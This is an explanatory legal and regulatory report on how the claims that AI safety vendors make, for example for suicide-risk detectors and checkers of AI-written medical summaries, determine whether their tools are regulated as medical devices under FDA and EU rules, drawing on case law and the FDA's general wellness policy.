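# How Claim Language Decides the Regulatory Status of AI Safety Tools

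## AI safety tools and the medical device rules that can reach them

Third-party AI safety vendors sell tools to test, filter or monitor AI systems that other people build or run. Some of these tools look for signs of suicide risk in chatbot conversations or for mistakes in AI-written medical notes, which brings them close to the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, while national authorities and private assessors do so in the European Union under a common regulation. Both systems decide whether a product is a device mainly by what its seller says it is for. A vendor can therefore change a tool's legal status by rewriting one sentence on its website, without changing the code. Lawyers call such a sentence a claim, a term that covers anything a seller says or shows about what the product does, including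 labels, sales talk and on-screen messages.

### What the vendors sell

The best-known AI safety tool is the guardrail, software that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs while the system runs and blocks, changes or flags some of them. It is usually a small classifier, a model that only sorts text into categories. Vendors also sell monitors, which search logs of past conversations for patterns that no single message shows, and test suites, which run a system through prepared prompts or simulated users before launch and score its answers.

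AI safety tools can involve health because users raise health problems with chatbots. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. According to the same newsletter, a dozen product-liability cases over ChatGPT's role in suicides and other mental-health harms are now in one proceeding in San Francisco. Companies that run chatbots therefore have a reason to buy tools that detect these conversations. Chatbots can also strengthen users' delusions by going along with them. In hospitals, generative models sometimes write fluent but false sentences, and an error in a patient's summary can reach the next doctor.

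General-purpose guardrails handle suicide risk poorly. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro et al., 2026) explains that they detect the presence of a sensitive topic, so they may treat a user who mentions a friend's past self-harm like a user who intends it now. The paper's classifier, built mostly at the digital health company Sword Health and released for anyone to use, labels each user message as safe, self-harm risk or harm to others, based on the whole conversation so far. It counts a complaint about drowning in work as safe, but not indirect talk of wanting to die. The chatbot's operator can then soften the chatbot's tone, show a crisis line or bring in a person.

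To test the classifier, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with Sword's chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of the user messages. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.982, meaning it would score a random risky message above a random safe one about 98 times in 100. The result is good, but the evidence is limited, because only about 42 of the messages (3.7%) carried a risk label and none came from a real patient. The task description includes a disclaimer that the classifier "is not intended for clinical diagnosis or treatment recommendation", and its developers prefer to call it a signal detector. They place it outside diagnosis even though it sorts people's messages by suicide risk, with labels from clinical psychologists. Whether medical device rules apply to it may depend on whether a regulator agrees.

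### What a medical device is, and what the status brings

In US law, a product is a device if it is intended for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, and software can qualify. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that the FDA does not typically regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness information. This is partly because Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists them: administrative support for health facilities, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the storage and display of certain data, and some decision support for clinicians. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar definition that also covers monitoring, prediction and prognosis,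 which matters for a tool that estimates what a person may do next.

Device status brings duties that last as long as the product is on sale. In the United States every maker must register with the FDA, list its devices, run a quality system (written procedures for design, testing and complaints) and report adverse events. A vendor whose device missed a suicidal user who then died would probably have to report it. Beyond that, the burden depends on the class: I for low risk, II for moderate, III for high. Most AI devices so far are in Class II. Many Class I products need no premarket review, which is the FDA's check before sale. The others take one of these routes:

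| Route | When it applies | FDA's time target | Standard fee, fiscal year 2026 | Share of AI devices up to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market | 90 review days | about $26,000 | 96.7% |
| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with nothing equivalent on the market | 150 review days | about $174,000 | 2.9% |
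| Premarket approval | High risk; the maker needs clinical evidence | 180 review days | about $579,000 | 0.4% |

The shares come from studies that the consultancy IntuitionLabs collected in *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and the fees are the FDA's published rates, which are lower for small businesses. Review days exclude the time a vendor spends answering the FDA's questions. The median time from submission to clearance for AI devices was 142 days in 2025. The fee is usually a small part of the total cost, since the vendor also has to pay for testing, documentation and a quality system.

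Updates may be a bigger problem for a safety vendor than the fee. The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, while a guardrail vendor retrains its classifier whenever users find a new way around it. A significant change generally requires a new submission, unless the FDA has agreed in advance to a "predetermined change control plan" that sets out which changes the maker will make and how it will check them. An industry analysis cited by IntuitionLabs counted 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, of which 30 had such a plan. The FDA's own list now shows more than 295 for that year.

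In the EU a device needs a CE marking, by which its maker declares that it meets the regulation. The device classes are I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a Class I software product can usually make the declaration alone. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is a private organisation designated by an EU state, must first examine the maker's quality system and technical file, and this commonly takes more than a year. The regulation's Rule 11 puts most medical software in Class IIa or higher, so a small vendor selling in Europe probably can't rely on its own declaration.

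### Sorting by purpose

A cooking thermometer and a fever thermometer can contain the same sensor, but only the second is a medical device, because its maker sells it for detecting fevers. Lawmakers could instead have classified products by technology, for example with one set of rules for every language model, or by measured risk. To measure risk, they could require testing a suicide-risk classifier on realistic cases, counting how many suicidal users it misses and how many others it wrongly flags, and regulate it if it does enough harm. Under either scheme, the classifier's status would not depend on how its vendor described it.

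Regulators can sort products by purpose before anyone has data on them, and doing so keeps cooking thermometers out of the medical device rules. But it also gives sellers considerable control over whether their products are regulated, and it misses products that people use for their health but nobody sells for that purpose. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, objects to the principle itself. He told the trade publication MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of companion chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

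Risk matters later, when it helps set the device's class. Even then, clearance is weak evidence that a product helps patients. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 AI devices on the US market, which found that 1.6% cited a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes. That is roughly what one should expect, since a 510(k) compares a product with an older one.

### Where things stood in late 2026

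The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The update of 4 September 2026 had 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June. About three quarters are for radiology, and 335 date from 2025. Lower figures, such as the roughly 1,450 that the Congressional Research Service gave in June, come from earlier versions of the list. The FDA compiles the list by searching its own public summaries for AI terms and warns that it is incomplete.

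A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that none of these devices is generative, meaning built on AI that produces new text or images. But the maker of UpDoc, an app that talks adults with type 2 diabetes through their insulin doses under a plan their doctor sets, bills it as the first FDA-cleared software with patient-facing large language models. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc mentions a "Conversation Service" and voice or text input, but no language model. It places the app in Class II, compares it with an older insulin-dosing product, and requires that any later update keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Its entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable".

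The consultancy Innolitics, in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), could not rule out that the June announcement by UpDoc's maker concerned a newer clearance, though Steptoe's newsletter treated the two clearances as the same a few weeks later. If they are the same, the review took 85 days, from 29 September to 23 December 2025. UpDoc could be LLM-enabled and still fall outside the FDA's working definition of generative AI-enabled devices. That definition, in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), covers devices to which generative methods are integral, and the agency may regard UpDoc as a dose calculator and its chat as incidental. The case also shows how a device's stated purpose determines its classification, since UpDoc was cleared as a dose calculator because its maker said it was for calculating doses.

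Moen (2026) checked the list on 29 September for the maker of a mental-health app and reported in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* that none of its 1,614 devices is a generative AI product for a mental-health condition. Steptoe's newsletter makes the broader claim that the FDA has authorised no AI device of any kind for mental health. If so, a vendor seeking clearance for a suicide-risk detector would have little to claim equivalence to and would probably face the De Novo route, which is slower and more expensive. The detector might even be placed in Class III, which an FDA advisory committee considered among the safeguards for generative mental-health devices in November 2025, according to *The AI Chatbot Is In* (Lenz, 2025). The committee had therapy chatbots in mind, however, and a detector that never talks to the patient has a decent argument for lighter regulation.

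Companies cannot yet plan around the FDA's coming policy on generative AI devices. On 18 August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that by 3 November the agency had received hundreds of comments but still only planned to develop a policy. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most companies with generative tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by keeping to jobs, such as paperwork, that do not trigger device rules. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. A safety vendor can also avoid device rules, often just by choosing how it words its claims.

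### Two worked examples

Two invented products make the choice concrete. The crisis detector is a guardrail that a vendor sells to companies running chatbots. It goes through each conversation for signs of suicide risk and acts when its score passes a threshold. The vendor is weighing four descriptions:

1. "Blocks unsafe chatbot replies."
2. "Flags conversations that mention self-harm for human review."
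3. "Identifies users at risk of suicide."
4. "Identifies users at risk of suicide with 90% sensitivity", together with an alert to a clinician. Sensitivity is the share of users truly at risk whom the tool catches.

All four wordings describe the same classifier. Their subject changes from the chatbot's replies to the topic of a conversation and then to a person's health. Wording 4 adds a number that someone could check and a clinician who may act on it. A buyer would also learn the most from Wording 4 about whether the tool works well.

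The summary checker, which is for hospitals, compares an AI-written summary of a patient's care with the patient's record and marks each statement that the record does not support. For example, if the summary says the patient has no drug allergies but the record shows a reaction to penicillin, the checker highlights the line and the clinician decides what to do. Although the vendor can honestly describe this as proofreading, the text concerns a particular patient, and a clinician who trusts an unmarked line may prescribe based on it.

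For each wording of the claim about the detector, and for the checker, the vendor has to determine whether the tool is legally a medical device, separately in the United States and the EU. If it is, the resulting duties may fall on the vendor or on the company that builds the tool into its own product. The claim needs evidence whether or not the tool is a device. It also matters to everyone who relies on these tools whether such rules lead vendors to describe their products accurately or to settle for wording 1 when they know that wording 3 is true.

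## How US law works out what a tool is intended for

The vendor of the crisis detector has to start with section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, where Congress defines a device. The definition covers almost any kind of article, including parts and accessories, provided it has a medical purpose. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy on low-risk health products, reproduces the text, which lists these purposes:

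- "diagnosis of disease or other conditions";
- "cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease";
- an effect on the structure or any function of the body.

A classifier that reads text does not act on the body, so only the purposes about disease matter here. A tool for diagnosis can be a device if it concerns a disease or some "other condition", while a tool for prevention or treatment has to concern a disease. A claim to detect something can therefore make a tool a device when a claim to prevent the same thing would not. This makes suicide tools hard to classify, because suicide is an act that few people would call a disease. Software that meets the definition can still avoid device status under one of the exclusions Congress added in 2016, such as the one for healthy-lifestyle software.

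### What counts as evidence of intent

The FDA explains "intended" in a short regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), cited as 21 CFR 801.4. The term refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling, or of their representatives. "Objective" means that the FDA or a court infers the intent from evidence, so it does little to help a founder to say, even sincerely, that they never thought of the detector as medical.

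Almost any relevant evidence can help show what a tool is intended for. The FDA published the current wording of its rule, with a long defence of it, in the Federal Register (2021). The table pairs examples that the FDA or the courts have used with what a crisis detector's vendor might do.

| Kind of evidence | Example from the FDA or the courts | Possible parallel for the crisis detector |
|---|---|---|
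| Labels and advertising | A label that presents honey as a cure for many diseases | A web page about finding suicidal users |
| Other statements by the seller or its staff | Remarks in training sessions, marketing memos | A salesperson tells a clinic that the tool spots patients in danger |
| Implied claims | A device with the name "CardioCalm" | A product name that ends in "Dx", the usual shorthand for diagnosis |
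| Design or composition | Software with a diagnostic function in a product whose stated use excludes diagnosis | A threshold that the vendor tuned against psychologists' ratings of suicide risk |
| Circumstances of sale | Balloons of laughing gas on sale outside a rock concert | Sales only to psychiatric practices |
| Knowledge of actual use | An online shop marks gas cartridges "For Food Use Only" but knows that buyers inhale the gas | Support tickets about patients whom a clinic admitted after an alert |

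A single piece of evidence can be enough to establish intended use, or several weak pieces can add up. A company's statements do not have to be public to count. In a 2016 case against the device maker Vascular Solutions, a federal court in Texas called it absurd to consider only what a company had told the market. A vendor's internal slides and emails can therefore matter as much as its website.

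Design evidence is hard to apply to software, because a model often computes more than its interface shows. The crisis detector might produce a suicide-risk score for every user while the customer sees only a blocked reply. When the FDA reviews software, it may exclude a function that the maker has locked, but the maker must obtain any clearance the function needs before unlocking it. That practice concerns products already under review, so it doesn't settle the status of a hidden score in an unreviewed guardrail. It suggests, though, that making the score available to customers would count as a new use.

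### Knowing how customers use it

The 2021 amendment mostly concerned whether a maker's knowledge of an unapproved use could make that use an intended one. The old regulation required a maker who knew that people used its product for an unapproved purpose to supply labelling for that purpose. Companies feared that just finding out what doctors did could give their products a new intended use. The FDA proposed deleting the requirement in 2015, then in January 2017 issued a version that relied on the "totality of the evidence". Industry groups petitioned against it, the agency postponed it repeatedly, and it never took effect. The present text has applied since 1 September 2021 (FDA Law Blog, *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*).

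Under the new proviso, the FDA will not treat a company as intending an unapproved use "based solely" on its knowledge that health care providers use the device that way. One commenter asked the agency to delete "solely" because it implies that knowledge still counts alongside other evidence, but the FDA kept the word for that reason.

The proviso probably doesn't protect a safety vendor. It applies to devices that the FDA has approved, cleared, authorised or exempted from premarket notification. The agency added in a footnote that its position does not extend to products that nobody yet lawfully markets as medical products for any use, such as a guardrail sold as ordinary software. The proviso also mentions only health care providers, and most companies that run chatbots are not providers.

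Suppose that the vendor sells under wording 1, "Blocks unsafe chatbot replies", and then learns that a telehealth company uses its internal scores to decide which patients to call. The maker of a cleared device could point to the proviso, but this vendor could only argue that its knowledge is weak evidence of intent. That argument might succeed, because under the regulation knowledge can indicate intent but doesn't automatically do so. The issue is likely to come up, since guardrail vendors tend to learn a lot about their customers through logs and support calls.

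### When the claim decides, and when it doesn't

In some cases the seller's claim is almost enough to decide a product's legal status. A federal court in Michigan held in 1963 that jars of honey were a drug because the seller presented honey as a remedy for various diseases. Without that claim, they would have been food. The FDA has no authority over liquid silicone for industrial use, but the government prosecuted a clinic operator who injected it to enlarge people's bodies, and her victims' accounts of what she had promised helped to prove the intended use. Intent matters in other areas of law too. For example, a car would fall under aviation rules only if someone intended it to fly.

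At the other extreme, courts have found intent where the seller made no medical claim or denied one. In the laughing gas case, from 2001, a federal court in Washington reasoned that sellers at a rock concert did not need labels because buyers already knew what the balloons were for. It thought the missing label might even strengthen the case against them. In a 1992 case over surgeons' gloves, the manufacturer argued that it did not intend them for medical procedures. The court disagreed, noting that the only customer, the US government, bought them only for medical use and that the cornstarch on them was a type used only with medical gloves. In 1984 an appeals court relied on evidence that included testimony that people had treated patients with a "radiation detector", the seller's training programme and its financial arrangements.

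The FDA uses these decisions to argue that a company could otherwise escape regulation by keeping quiet. It says that very few courts, if any, have excluded evidence merely because it was not promotional. The argument is fair, but the agency is defending its own authority and chose the cases. Many of them involve people selling intoxicants or disguised prescription drugs, and a judge might hesitate to extend them to an honest software company. The Supreme Court has not settled whether intended use depends on claims. The majority declined to decide the question in its 2000 decision on tobacco. Four dissenting justices thought it does not depend on them, because the Act "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'".

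For a text classifier, much depends on whether it is more like the honey or the gloves. The FDA accepts that claims may be especially important when a product has no physiological effect, as with honey, and a classifier has none. That favours a vendor who makes no medical claim, since there may be little other evidence of a medical purpose. But gloves have no physiological effect either, and the court still looked at who bought them and why. On this reasoning, a detector sold under wording 1 would probably avoid regulation as a medical device if it were sold for use in thousands of customer-service chatbots, but not if it were sold only to psychiatric clinics.

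### Why a true claim is no defence

A vendor might object that wording 3, "Identifies users at risk of suicide", is true, and that the government should not penalise true speech. The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise, made a broader version of this objection to the 2021 rule, complaining in *In re FDA Amendments to "Intended Uses" Regulations* (2021) that the FDA could now treat almost any statement by a manufacturer as implicit promotion.

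The FDA responds that it regulates the sale of the product and uses the speech only as evidence of what the product is for. Several courts have accepted this, including the federal appeals court in Washington in 2004 and 2019. In the 2019 case, about e-cigarettes, the judges wrote that premarket rules "do not ban manufacturers from making accurate claims" but require them to substantiate those claims. Another appeals court ruled differently in 2012 and protected truthful promotion of a drug for unapproved uses. The FDA had already approved that drug for another use, so a vendor whose detector has no clearance can't rely on the decision.

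The answer holds up legally, but a practical problem remains. If wording 3 makes the detector a device that requires premarket review, a vendor needs the FDA's permission to sell it under that wording, even if it already has good evidence for the claim. The vendor can sell the detector at once under wording 1 if the rest of its conduct matches that wording.

### What a disclaimer can do

Many vendors add a disclaimer such as "not intended to diagnose any condition". Courts have often given such disclaimers no weight. In a 1985 case, sellers of a cocaine substitute labelled it "incense" and "not for drug use". The appeals court wrote that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent". A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana marked "not for human consumption". The judge told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the evidence,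 and they convicted the shop's operators. Another jury convicted a man on all 23 counts for selling the active ingredients of Viagra and similar drugs "for research only".

Those disclaimers were plainly false, so the cases are weaker evidence about true ones. The FDA's list includes no disclaimer that worked, but the agency was collecting cases that supported its position. A disclaimer probably helps most when the product's intended use is ambiguous and all the other evidence supports it. For the detector, that would mean a contract that bars clinical use, a screen that shows a topic label instead of a risk score, and a sales team that turns away psychiatric clinics. The disclaimer would then serve as an instruction to buyers, and the vendor could show that it was sincere.

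Christian Espinosa, who runs a medical device cybersecurity consultancy, told the trade publication TechInformed that a "not medical advice" notice does not protect a company whose product acts like a clinician. He advised companies to make their claims, interface and model behaviour fit one intended use. Consultants have a commercial reason to urge caution, but his advice matches the case law. *FDA's 2026 General Wellness Policy and What It Means for Manufacturers* (2026), a law firm's note in National Law Review, describes the test as the overall impression created by a product's claims, displays and prompts. It cites the FDA's 2025 warning letter to the wearables company WHOOP, which had described blood pressure estimates as "medical grade".

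MindGuard, the Sword Health classifier, is a harder case because it combines a disclaimer of clinical diagnosis with risk labels from psychologists. If a company sold the same model with the same disclaimer, the FDA could treat the psychologists' labels as evidence of a medical purpose. The company could reasonably reply that a tool can draw on clinical expertise without making a clinical judgment, and either side could win.

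### Is suicide risk a "condition"?

Everything so far assumes that finding suicidal users would be a medical purpose. None of the court decisions that the FDA cites deals with suicide risk, so support for this assumption has to come from the statute and from how clinicians treat that risk.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019), the law professor Mason Marks separates "medical" suicide prediction, which hospitals and researchers do with patient records, from "social" suicide prediction, which companies do with people's posts, searches and purchases. Privacy law, research ethics boards and medical ethics govern the medical kind. Marks found the social kind "almost completely unregulated" and wrote that agencies including the FDA had taken little or no interest in it.

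His main example resembles the crisis detector. In 2017 Facebook announced it was using AI to identify suicidal intent in posts. The system rated words and phrases for risk, and trained staff decided whether to ask the police to visit the user. Marks counted at least 3,500 such visits. Facebook trained the system on posts that users reported and on its moderators' decisions about them, not on records of actual suicides. Marks concluded that the system might only be predicting what users and moderators perceive as suicide risk.

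*Scholar Urges FDA Oversight Of Commercial Suicide Prediction Technologies*, a summary of Marks's December 2018 article in the Washington Post, quotes him saying that the FDA could treat these tools like "mobile health apps or software-based medical devices". Another summary, *Health Law Scholar Contends Facebook's Suicide Risk Scoring Software Constitutes Practice of Medicine*, reports his argument that Facebook's scoring and its calls to the police amounted to practising medicine. But his distinction between medical and social prediction is based on who makes a prediction and with what data, whereas section 201(h) depends on purpose. A prediction from social media posts can have a medical purpose. The FDA's lack of interest in 2019 doesn't prove otherwise, since an agency may leave a product alone because it has other priorities.

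There are decent reasons to say that suicide risk is not a condition. It is a forecast of what someone may do, and its causes include unemployment and abuse as well as illness. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it. Marks cites US government estimates that 9.8 million adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2015 and about 1.4 million made an attempt. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, notes that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against using such models to predict repeat self-harm, partly because they perform poorly. But a tool that performs poorly can still have a medical purpose, just as an inaccurate fever thermometer is still a medical device.

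The arguments on the other side seem stronger. The statute covers "other conditions" as well as disease, and suicidal thinking is something a person has now, not only a future event. Marks himself writes of "a diagnosis of suicidal thoughts" entering a patient's permanent record. According to the systematic review, suicide risk affects clinical decisions from referral to discharge. Hospitals also study this kind of prediction as part of care. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a system that uses a risk model to guide screening.

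The FDA's treatment of a cancer product weakens a vendor's argument that predicting is different from diagnosing. In May 2025 the agency authorised software from Clairity that reads a mammogram and estimates the risk of breast cancer over the next five years. According to the summary from Innolitics (2025), the software does not diagnose or detect cancer or make care recommendations. It is still a device, so saying that a tool does not diagnose may narrow its intended use without taking it outside the law. The comparison is imperfect because cancer is undoubtedly a disease and Clairity's software is for radiologists.

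The FDA would probably treat suicide risk as a condition, and a court would probably agree. A claim to prevent suicide is less certain to be covered, because the statute's wording on prevention applies only to diseases. Espinosa still counts a claim to prevent self-harm as a medical claim, and the FDA could say that the tool mitigates depression, which is a disease.

### The four wordings

Wording 4, "Identifies users at risk of suicide with 90% sensitivity", together with an alert to a clinician, clearly meets the definition of a device. Doctors and regulators usually describe diagnostic tests by their sensitivity, and the alert makes the result part of the user's care. The vendor could still argue that the tool qualifies for the clinical decision support exclusion, which has four criteria of its own.

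Wording 1, "Blocks unsafe chatbot replies", clearly falls outside the definition of a medical device, because it describes what a chatbot produces and doesn't mention any user's health. The product's status depends on the rest of the evidence, since its classifier looks for signs of suicide risk. The vendor can defend this as the way to recognise an unsafe reply, because some answers are harmless to most people but dangerous to a suicidal person. That defence would be hard to sustain if the vendor's sales staff promised more in meetings or if it sold the hidden scores separately.

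Wording 3, "Identifies users at risk of suicide", is arguable but probably makes the tool a medical device. The claim is about a person, and "identifies" is close to "diagnose". The vendor's best defence is that suicide risk is not a condition, but no court decision supports that argument. A disclaimer would help little because it would contradict the claim.

Wording 2, "Flags conversations that mention self-harm for human review", is the least certain of the four. Read literally, it describes sorting text by topic, as a profanity filter does, and a person makes any judgment about the user. Sonar Mental Health, which offers students wellbeing coaching by chat, works in a similar way. It told TechInformed that its software flags possible risk by keyword and topic, that human coaches then ask safety questions, and that the service does not diagnose. The detector is probably not a device if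 the reviewers are content moderators who decide whether to show a crisis line. It is more likely to be one if they are clinicians, or if the screen ranks users by how likely they are to harm themselves. The vendor may therefore have to accept a less useful screen to reduce its legal risk.

The summary checker at first seems less likely to meet the definition, because comparing a summary with a record finds errors in a document rather than diseases in a patient. But a hospital buys the tool so that clinicians can rely on the summary when they treat someone, and a sales claim such as "prevents medication errors" would make that purpose explicit. The checker's vendor has more reason than the detector's vendor to look closely at the exclusion for decision support.

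## Keeping a tool within the general wellness policy

Many chatbot developers deliberately describe their products as wellness or companionship tools to avoid device status, according to *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), from the research institute Data & Society. The crisis detector's vendor may be tempted to do the same. It may also have customers who run such chatbots and don't want its claims to weaken their own case against device status.

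### The exclusion and the policy

Section 520(o)(1)(B) of the Act excludes software from the device definition if it is for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. The device definition is narrower on prevention, covering claims to prevent a disease but not claims to prevent other conditions. If suicide risk is a condition, a vendor who claims to prevent suicide can't use the exclusion, although its software may not be a device in the first place.

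The FDA's general wellness policy goes further than the statute. In the current version, dated 6 January 2026, the FDA states that it does not intend to examine low-risk general wellness products to see whether they are devices or, if they are, whether they follow the device rules. The policy covers physical goods such as exercise equipment as well as software. A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to users and other people.

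The statute protects a vendor better than the policy does. *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device. Software whose seller links a healthy lifestyle to a particular disease gets only enforcement discretion, which is the FDA's stated choice not to enforce the rules against it. The agency can reverse that choice. The law firm Cooley, in *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance*, notes that the FDA issued the 2026 version of the policy as final without asking for public comments. It adds that Congress attached no risk test to the statutory exclusion. A vendor whose software clearly fits the statute could therefore argue that its risk is irrelevant, though the FDA applies a risk test to software anyway.

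### Managing stress and treating an anxiety disorder

The policy accepts two kinds of wellness claim. General-health claims concern weight, fitness, relaxation or stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep or sexual function, and mention no disease. Disease-related claims may name a chronic disease, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" it or "may help living well with" it. The link between lifestyle and disease must also be generally accepted, for instance in peer-reviewed journals or statements by medical associations.

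Small differences in wording can determine whether a mental health product stays within the policy. Software that plays music to "soothe and relax" and to "manage stress" is not a device. Software that records sleep, work and exercise can be sold with the claim that tracking these may help people live well with anxiety. The same software would fall outside the policy if it were sold with the claim that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder". So would a product claimed to treat anorexia or a computer game claimed to diagnose autism.

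FDA psychiatrist Gioia Guerrieri gave more examples at a public meeting on mental-health devices in November 2025 (*Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025). She said that an app with daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device. An app that offers people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder a "skill of the day" for anxious moments meets the definition of a device, but the FDA does not enforce its device requirements because the risk is low. An app that delivers computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders needs premarket review.

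The FDA tolerates the "skill of the day" app under a separate policy on low-risk software. A vendor whose tool fails the wellness test may be able to rely on that policy instead, but it is a poor fallback for the crisis detector. Missing a suicidal user may contribute to a death, while little harm comes from an app that fails to offer a breathing exercise.

The wellness policy doesn't mention suicide or self-harm. None of its approved subjects covers finding people in danger, and the detector does not promote any healthy habit. A vendor could call the detector a "stress management" tool, but that would understate what it does.

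### What counts as low risk

A product fails the risk test if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. The FDA also recommends checking whether it already regulates products of the same type. These tests suit physical goods, and a vendor may assume that software that only reads text will pass them.

Errors can also be dangerous. In an example about exercise trackers, the FDA acknowledges that a tracker may be inaccurate but concludes that the technology is still low risk "in the absence of disease or medical condition claims". A seller's claim about disease can therefore affect both factors, by changing the product's purpose and by making its mistakes count as a safety risk.

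### Five features that take a product outside

The 2026 policy includes a new list of features, any one of which disqualifies a product. They count whether they appear in the labelling, the advertising, the user interface or the way the product works:

1. a reference to a specific disease, clinical condition or diagnostic threshold;
2. an alert or prompt that recommends or requires a specific clinical action;
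3. treatment guidance meant to inform or direct medical care;
4. a claim of clinical equivalence, clinical accuracy, or medical or clinical grade, or a claim to replace a device the FDA has authorised;
5. a statement that the product is for diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease or condition.

The ban on claims of clinical accuracy is the most awkward for a safety vendor because it applies even to true claims. This policy treats an accuracy figure from a good clinical study the same as an invented one.

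It is unclear whether the list applies to software that only reads text. The list follows a passage on non-invasive sensors, such as optical sensors in wristbands, that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose and similar values, but the sentence introducing it refers simply to "products". The Congressional Research Service describes the 2026 additions as criteria for wearables and notes that the update does not specifically address AI products, which suggests a narrow reading.

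Cooley found an inconsistency that also suggests the list covers only sensor products. The list rules out any reference to a specific disease, yet disease-related wellness claims refer to one by definition. If the list applied to all products, the FDA would have disqualified its own example of an app for living well with anxiety. The narrower reading removes that conflict for ordinary software. Still, Cooley itself presents the list as a general boundary, and an FDA official who wanted to act against a chatbot could rely on the plain wording.

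It is disputed whether the policy's restrictions on products that display bodily measurements also apply to text software. For most claims the answer makes no difference, because a tool that screens for a condition or guides treatment already fails the requirement that its maker intend it only for general wellness. It matters for a product such as a stress-coaching chatbot whose seller says it recognises stress as accurately as a clinician does. That seller can argue that the chatbot falls within the policy only if the restrictions don't cover text software. A cautious vendor should assume they do. Text software is then worse off than wearables, because it has to observe the restrictions but doesn't benefit from the permission to display bodily measurements.

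### Suggesting that someone see a professional

A wellness product may tell its user that an evaluation by a healthcare professional could help when its outputs fall outside the range for general wellness. The notice must meet four conditions:

- It does not name a disease or medical condition.
- It does not call the result abnormal, pathological or diagnostic.
- It contains no clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation.
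- It is not part of ongoing alerts or monitoring meant to manage a disease or condition.

This relaxes the FDA's earlier position. Cooley notes that the 2019 policy did not address notices and that the FDA had treated alerts as evidence of a diagnostic purpose in warning letters, including a 2021 letter to Owlet, which makes baby monitors. In some cases, a notice may also go to someone other than the user. The FDA's examples of products that are not devices include a diet app that alerts a healthcare provider or family member to "unhealthy dietary activity".

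The conditions would allow a chatbot to say "You might find it helpful to talk to a professional," but not "Your messages suggest a high risk of suicide. Please see a psychiatrist today." The second message may be more useful to somebody in danger. Even mentioning the American crisis line without naming the problem is hard, because it is called the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. The FDA would probably not object to the name, but it wrote the conditions with wristbands in mind and has not explained how they apply to a conversation.

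### The WHOOP case

WHOOP sells a fitness band with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After one calibration with an ordinary cuff, the feature estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from readings taken during sleep. The company's website promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports that the "MG" in the new band's name stood for medical grade.

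WHOOP told the FDA in June 2025 that its blood pressure feature was not for diagnosis and that section 520(o)(1)(B) excluded it. The agency rejected both arguments in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July. It wrote that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the seller calls it. It pointed to the feature's gauge, which showed a target range in green, yellow and orange, and to other blood pressure monitors it had cleared whose labels did not mention diagnosis. It gave WHOOP's disclaimers little weight, partly because some customers were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

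The FDA also found that the feature was not "unrelated" to a disease and did not encourage a healthy lifestyle. It was not low risk either, because someone with hypertension who got a falsely low reading might feel reassured and delay treatment, which could lead to a stroke or heart attack.

WHOOP refused to switch the feature off. It replied publicly that the feature was meant to help people understand how their bodies respond to daily life, "not to diagnose or treat any condition" (SGB Media, *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*). The company had checked its estimates against clinical readings and said that the FDA had not questioned their accuracy. *Blood Pressure Rising*, by the lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), called the FDA's approach aggressive and noted that the health secretary had told Congress weeks earlier that he wanted every American to use wearables, including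 WHOOP's.

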